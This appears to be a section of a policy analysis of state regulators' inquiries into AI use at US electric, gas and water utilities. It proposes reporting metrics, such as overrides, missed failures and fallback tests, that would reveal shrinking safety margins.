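The trade publication Utility Dive reports that each utility must file "a complete inventory" of AI uses in its operations. The commission will judge the utility's policies and procedures for "adequacy and robustness" against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, which leaves the commission a lot of room for judgement. NIST's general framework is an obvious candidate, but NIST is still working on its version for critical infrastructure.

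The commission is worried about invented output, bias, lack of transparency, privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Brittleness usually means that a system works well in familiar conditions and fails abruptly outside them, as a forecasting model might in a storm unlike any in its training data. These are all faults in the AI or attacks on it, but a utility can also lose safety margin because its AI works well and managers cut inspections as a result. The regulators' phrase "growing dependency", quoted in the headline of *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026), comes closer to describing this problem.

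The commission defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This covers systems that forecast demand or predict maintenance needs, whether or not they count as safety components. Read literally, it might also cover a relay that cuts the power at a fixed current. Utilities will have to decide which systems count, and if one lists 30 and another lists 300, the difference may only reflect how they read the definition.

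The order is binding. Under the provision that a bill in the New York State Legislature would replace, a utility that knowingly disobeys a commission order can forfeit up to $100,000 per offence, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. A utility that knowingly filed 30 days late could therefore owe up to $3 million, but it would owe nothing under this provision for reporting a shrinking safety margin if it filed accurately and on time. That is sensible for an inquiry, since penalizing bad news would encourage utilities to leave it out.

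The utilities compile the inventories themselves, although Walton's headline calls the inquiry an audit. The commission can review the policies it receives, but it would have to visit the utilities or ask for operating records to find out whether staff follow those policies.

### Requests in Arizona and Connecticut

Arizona began earlier but asked utilities for less. On 24 March 2026, a commissioner opened an inquiry into AI at the state's electric, gas and larger water utilities. In the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry* (2026), she requests information on planning, forecasting, storm response and equipment purchases, and promises a workshop by the end of the year. The inquiry's title refers to using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", so utilities may mostly describe benefits. A utility could probably decline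 without penalty, because the commission only requested the information.

In August 2026, Arizona's utility regulator was still the only state regulator to have opened a formal examination of AI in the energy industry, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). No state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. A month later, New York went further by requiring answers.

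In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority for a similar review. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that they cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource Energy about adopting AI, and asked for an "extensive" review covering electric, gas and water systems.

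According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), the petition asks for details of each system, its level of human oversight and the protocols for using it. It covers customer service, metering, power plant maintenance and outside vendors. Tong cited cybersecurity and data privacy among his concerns, and Coleman said cost savings "cannot come at the expense of safety, reliability, or hard-fought consumer protections". The petition doesn't oblige utilities to do anything unless the authority acts on it.

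Public information is also lacking outside these states. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, plans to use AI agents that carry out multi-step processes on their own. Utility Dive reports that the utility declined to say which processes. It may have good reasons, but outsiders can't tell whether the agents will handle invoices or something that affects the power supply.

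### What a plain list can show

A regulator could compare even plain lists of utilities' systems and suppliers to find shared weaknesses that no utility can find from its own records. For example, if five utilities use the same supplier's model to predict storm damage, one bad update could mislead all five in the same storm, when they might also be counting on each other's repair crews. To reveal this, the lists would need to name the supplier and the version.

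Comparing a utility's successive lists of AI tools can show when a tool has been given more control. Google's cooling program went from giving recommendations to controlling equipment within two years. A utility's tool could change in the same way between two reports while keeping its name, so the list should state whether the tool informs staff, recommends an action or carries it out.

But a list can describe every system accurately without showing the loss of a safety margin. National Grid, a New York utility, uses a system called GridCARE to help free up grid capacity for large new customers. Suppose software like this examines a substation that can carry 100 MW and has a peak load of 80 MW. It finds room for a new customer that needs 15 MW, and planners approve the connection. Spare capacity at peak then falls from 20 MW to 5 MW.

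In the inventory, this would appear as a planning tool that controls nothing and whose results people review. The entry would be correct but would not show the missing 15 MW. The connection may still be safe, for example if the customer agrees to reduce its demand at peak times. The regulator would need to know the spare capacity before and after, and whether anyone had tested that agreement on a hot afternoon.

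### Fields that would show a trend

The following invented example is an electric utility's entry for a model that predicts transformer faults. The two columns cover the same half of the year, two years apart.

| Field | First report | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict transformer faults | Predict transformer faults |
| Human oversight | An engineer reviews each recommendation | An engineer reviews each recommendation |
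| AI policy | In force | In force |
| Inspections overdue | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections completed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Recommendations that engineers overruled | 50 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Failures with no warning from the model | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Time since staff last tested working without the model | 3 months | 27 months |

A commission that asked only for the first four fields would see no change. The other four suggest that the utility now inspects less, questions the model less and gets fewer warnings, though each figure should be interpreted with some care.

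**Deferred maintenance.** The utility has no overdue inspections because the model sets the due dates. The model lengthened the intervals, so only 600 inspections fell due, and staff completed them all. To make the cut visible, the utility would have to report its work against the schedule it used before adopting the AI. That comparison would show 400 fewer inspections than before. This may be a justified saving, but the regulator could then ask for the evidence.

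A backlog can also grow while the completion rate stays steady. If 1,000 inspections fall due every half-year and staff complete 950, the utility can report 95% each time. After five years, it has 500 overdue inspections. The report should therefore include the size of the backlog and the age of its oldest item.

If engineers' overrides fall from 50 to 10, the model may have improved or the engineers may have stopped checking it. Suppose 8 of the 10 overrides correctly rejected bad recommendations. The engineers would have accepted 2 bad recommendations if the model made 10 and 32 if it made 40, but the override count would be the same.

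The utility can tell the two cases apart by checking a random sample of the recommendations that engineers accepted. In a sample of 200, it would usually find no bad recommendations in the first case and should expect about six in the second. This requires people to inspect 200 transformers, but the utility has just saved 400 inspections. The regulator should also not treat a low override count as a sign of quality, because that would give managers a reason to discourage overrides.

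**Missed failures.** A model that still caught 80% of failures would miss eight or more out of 20 about 3% of the time, so the result in the table is a fairly strong warning. But a commission that receives 100 such entries each round should expect about three to look this bad by chance, so it could ask for an explanation after one bad report and require action if the next is also bad.

A small utility has too few failures to detect such a fall quickly on its own. In the nuclear example, detecting the same fall, from 80% to 60%, took about 35 faults. A small waterworks with two pump failures a year would need more than 17 years to collect that many, but forty such waterworks using the same monitor would do so in under six months. The regulator could pool their results only if they all counted missed failures in the same way, which is a good reason to give utilities a standard form.

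The date of the last fallback test is easy to report and hard to misread, and it is also useful to know if no test has ever been done. The result should include how long the handover took and the conditions at the time, as for a cooling plant. To check staff skills, the form could ask for the longest time that anyone on the duty roster has gone without working manually.

The utility Santee Cooper hopes that an AI weather model from Google will improve its forecasts and save millions of dollars a year. Its chief financial officer told journalists that a one-degree change in the temperature forecast can shift the utility's power needs by about 100 MW. A shortfall on a freezing winter day or a scorching afternoon could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. If the 100 MW figure holds in severe cold, a forecast six degrees too warm would leave the utility about 600 MW short. Utilities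 should therefore report forecast errors for the hottest and coldest days separately, and in megawatts.

The seasons also limit what a half-yearly report can show. If utilities file in mid-November and mid-May, one report covers mostly summer and the next mostly winter, so a regulator comparing consecutive reports could not tell a worse model from worse weather. It would have to compare each winter with earlier winters, and it would not have figures for three winters until spring 2029. It could shorten the wait by asking for records from the years before the order, including the years before the utility adopted the AI. Utilities should save those records now, because nobody can recreate the old inspection and failure rates once the data is deleted.

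Collecting all these figures for every chatbot and invoice reader would waste effort. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), a planning guide, sorts uses of AI into four levels of consequence. A regulator could require the trend figures only for the top two levels. If a utility lists 200 systems and 15 of them are in those levels, it would report 90 numbers instead of 1,200, at six trend figures per system.

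The level has to be adjustable, because a maintenance predictor matters more once engineers stop inspecting everything themselves. New York could avoid the weakness in the draft EU guidelines by requiring utilities to review the level whenever they remove an inspection, a backup or a staff position.

### Finding the systems that nobody listed

A utility can compile an honest inventory of its AI and still miss some systems. *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (EEPower, 2026), an industry opinion piece, claims that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise. It says the AI comes inside suppliers' platforms, analysis tools and control systems, often with no single person accountable for it. The article gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because a supplier can add a learned model to existing software in a routine update.

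The penalty for disobeying an order does not solve this problem, because a utility that overlooks a system has not left it out knowingly. A utility that searches less thoroughly might even be less likely to be penalized than one that searches carefully and then omits something.

A regulator can use the capture-recapture method described for railway defects to estimate how many AI systems have been missed. For example, if a survey of staff finds 40 systems, a search of purchasing records finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the two searches found 50 different systems, so both probably missed about 10.

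Both searches and the estimate would probably miss AI that arrived in an update, because staff may not have noticed it and nobody ordered it. The utility could ask each supplier to declare the learned models in its products and report any it adds later. It could also trace important decisions back to their sources. For example, staff could ask how each item got onto last month's inspection list, which may reveal a model that no department thought of as AI.

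### Mandatory grid standards

American power companies must already meet reliability standards administered by NERC and enforced by FERC. These standards apply to AI only indirectly. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether a company would face the same enforcement when an AI's decision breaks a standard as when a person's does. Companies can face penalties even for unintentional violations. NERC considers factors such as whether the company tried to conceal the violation, whether it reported the violation itself and whether it had a compliance programme, so good records of its AI's behaviour give a company some protection.

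NERC also has security standards for systems that can reach the computers controlling the main grid. Mondaq lists three that AI in operational technology must meet: CIP-005 on the network's outer defences, CIP-007 on managing system security, and CIP-010 on controlling changes. It warns that companies may struggle to comply if they update a model often or run it with little human oversight. For example, retraining fifteen models monthly would produce 180 changes a year.

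These rules help with drift because they require companies to record what they changed and when. But their purpose is security, so a forecasting model could be very well protected, with every change recorded, and still underestimate demand in severe cold. The rules also don't cover tools that never connect to the protected computers, such as one that ranks trees for trimming beside local lines.

Electricity markets test performance more directly than a review of policies does. Some generators are paid to promise they will be available when power is scarce, and they face penalties if they fail to deliver. According to Mondaq, these penalties apply when AI-optimised bidding or dispatch causes the failure.

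The weakness of penalizing generators that fail during scarcity events is that such events are rare. Suppose a generator uses AI to cut maintenance and saves $500,000 a year. The cuts raise its chance of failing in a scarcity event from 5% to 15%, these events happen once in five years on average, and each failure brings a $10 million penalty. The added penalties average 0.2 × 0.10 × $10 million = $200,000 a year, so the cuts are still profitable. The generator also has about an 86% chance of avoiding any penalty in the first five years. The penalty would have to exceed $25 million to make the cuts unprofitable, and even then a manager who expects to leave within five years might make them.

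| Measure | Binding? | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | Yes | The commission reviews policies, and utilities compile their own inventories | A financial penalty for knowingly disobeying the order |
| Arizona's inquiry | No, it requests information | The commission discusses the answers at a workshop | Probably nothing |
| Connecticut's petition | Not unless the regulator acts on it | The regulator, if it opens a review | Depends on what the regulator orders |
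| NERC's reliability and security standards | Yes | NERC, with enforcement by FERC | Penalties after a violation |
| Obligations to deliver power in shortages | Yes, for generators that take them on | The market operator | Penalties after a failure to deliver |

None of these measures requires a utility to stop using a tool when its safety margin shrinks. New York's order comes closest to revealing a shrinking margin before an incident occurs, if the commission asks for the right figures. Forthcoming federal rules will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents, including breaches that involve AI. Like the EU's duty to report serious incidents, these rules will apply only after an incident has occurred.

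A court or an insurer handling a claim may examine an AI system more thoroughly than a regulator does. Mondaq suggests that a generating company could be liable for negligence if it failed to test or supervise the system properly, and that standard insurance policies may exclude losses related to AI. An insurer that agreed to cover such losses would have a reason to ask when the fallback was last tested before it set a premium.

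### How much detail to require

EEPower's article argues against detailed rules because AI changes within months while rulemaking takes years, so a rule that specifies today's technology would soon become "compliance theater". It also warns that rules suited to one state may not work in another with rural cooperatives or a different mix of power stations. It recommends that states require human authority, auditability and accountability for outcomes, and leave the technical choices to utilities.

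This is a good argument against specifying a type of model or training method, but a much weaker one against specifying what utilities must measure. The number of failures without a warning, or the time since the last manual test, will mean the same thing even when the technology changes. Numbers are also needed to check whether utilities follow a principle such as accountability for outcomes. If regulators don't specify these numbers, each utility will choose its own, and it has little reason to choose one that makes its AI look bad.

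If EEPower could choose only one rule, it would require human authority over every action that changes the state of the grid, with a complete record that nobody can alter. A person could approve each action or approve a procedure in advance. Regulators could use the record to count overrides and reconstruct accidents. But advance approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. A procedure approved when the backup took four minutes to start may still be in force when the backup takes eight. The rule would also miss tools that do not change the grid's state, such as a model that decides which lines to inspect. The approval should therefore expire, or the rule should also cover cuts to safeguards.

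Utilities may object to reporting a detailed inventory, since a public list of which models control which equipment, along with their suppliers and weaknesses, would help attackers. EEPower proposes that regulators learn what a system does, what it may decide and how well it has performed, but not how it is built. NERC already allows confidential filings for sensitive details. A commission could keep the full inventory confidential and publish totals, such as the number of high-consequence systems whose fallback nobody has tested in the past year. Customers and outside researchers could then follow the trend without learning which substations are vulnerable.

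Regulators can also influence monitoring through the prices they approve. American utilities usually earn a return on equipment investments but recover running costs without a profit. EEPower says this pushes them towards AI on their own computers even when a cloud service would serve customers better. However, an on-site system has the safety advantage that it can keep working when the utility has to cut its outside connections.

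EEPower suggests treating the installation of an AI system as an investment, and its retraining and monitoring as recurring costs, like maintenance. This is logical, but it puts monitoring in the part of the budget that is easiest to cut. A utility that spends less than planned on running costs often keeps the difference until its next price review, and poor monitoring rarely causes a visible problem in that time. A commission could prevent this by approving a separate budget for monitoring and fallback tests and requiring the utility to return any unspent money to customers.
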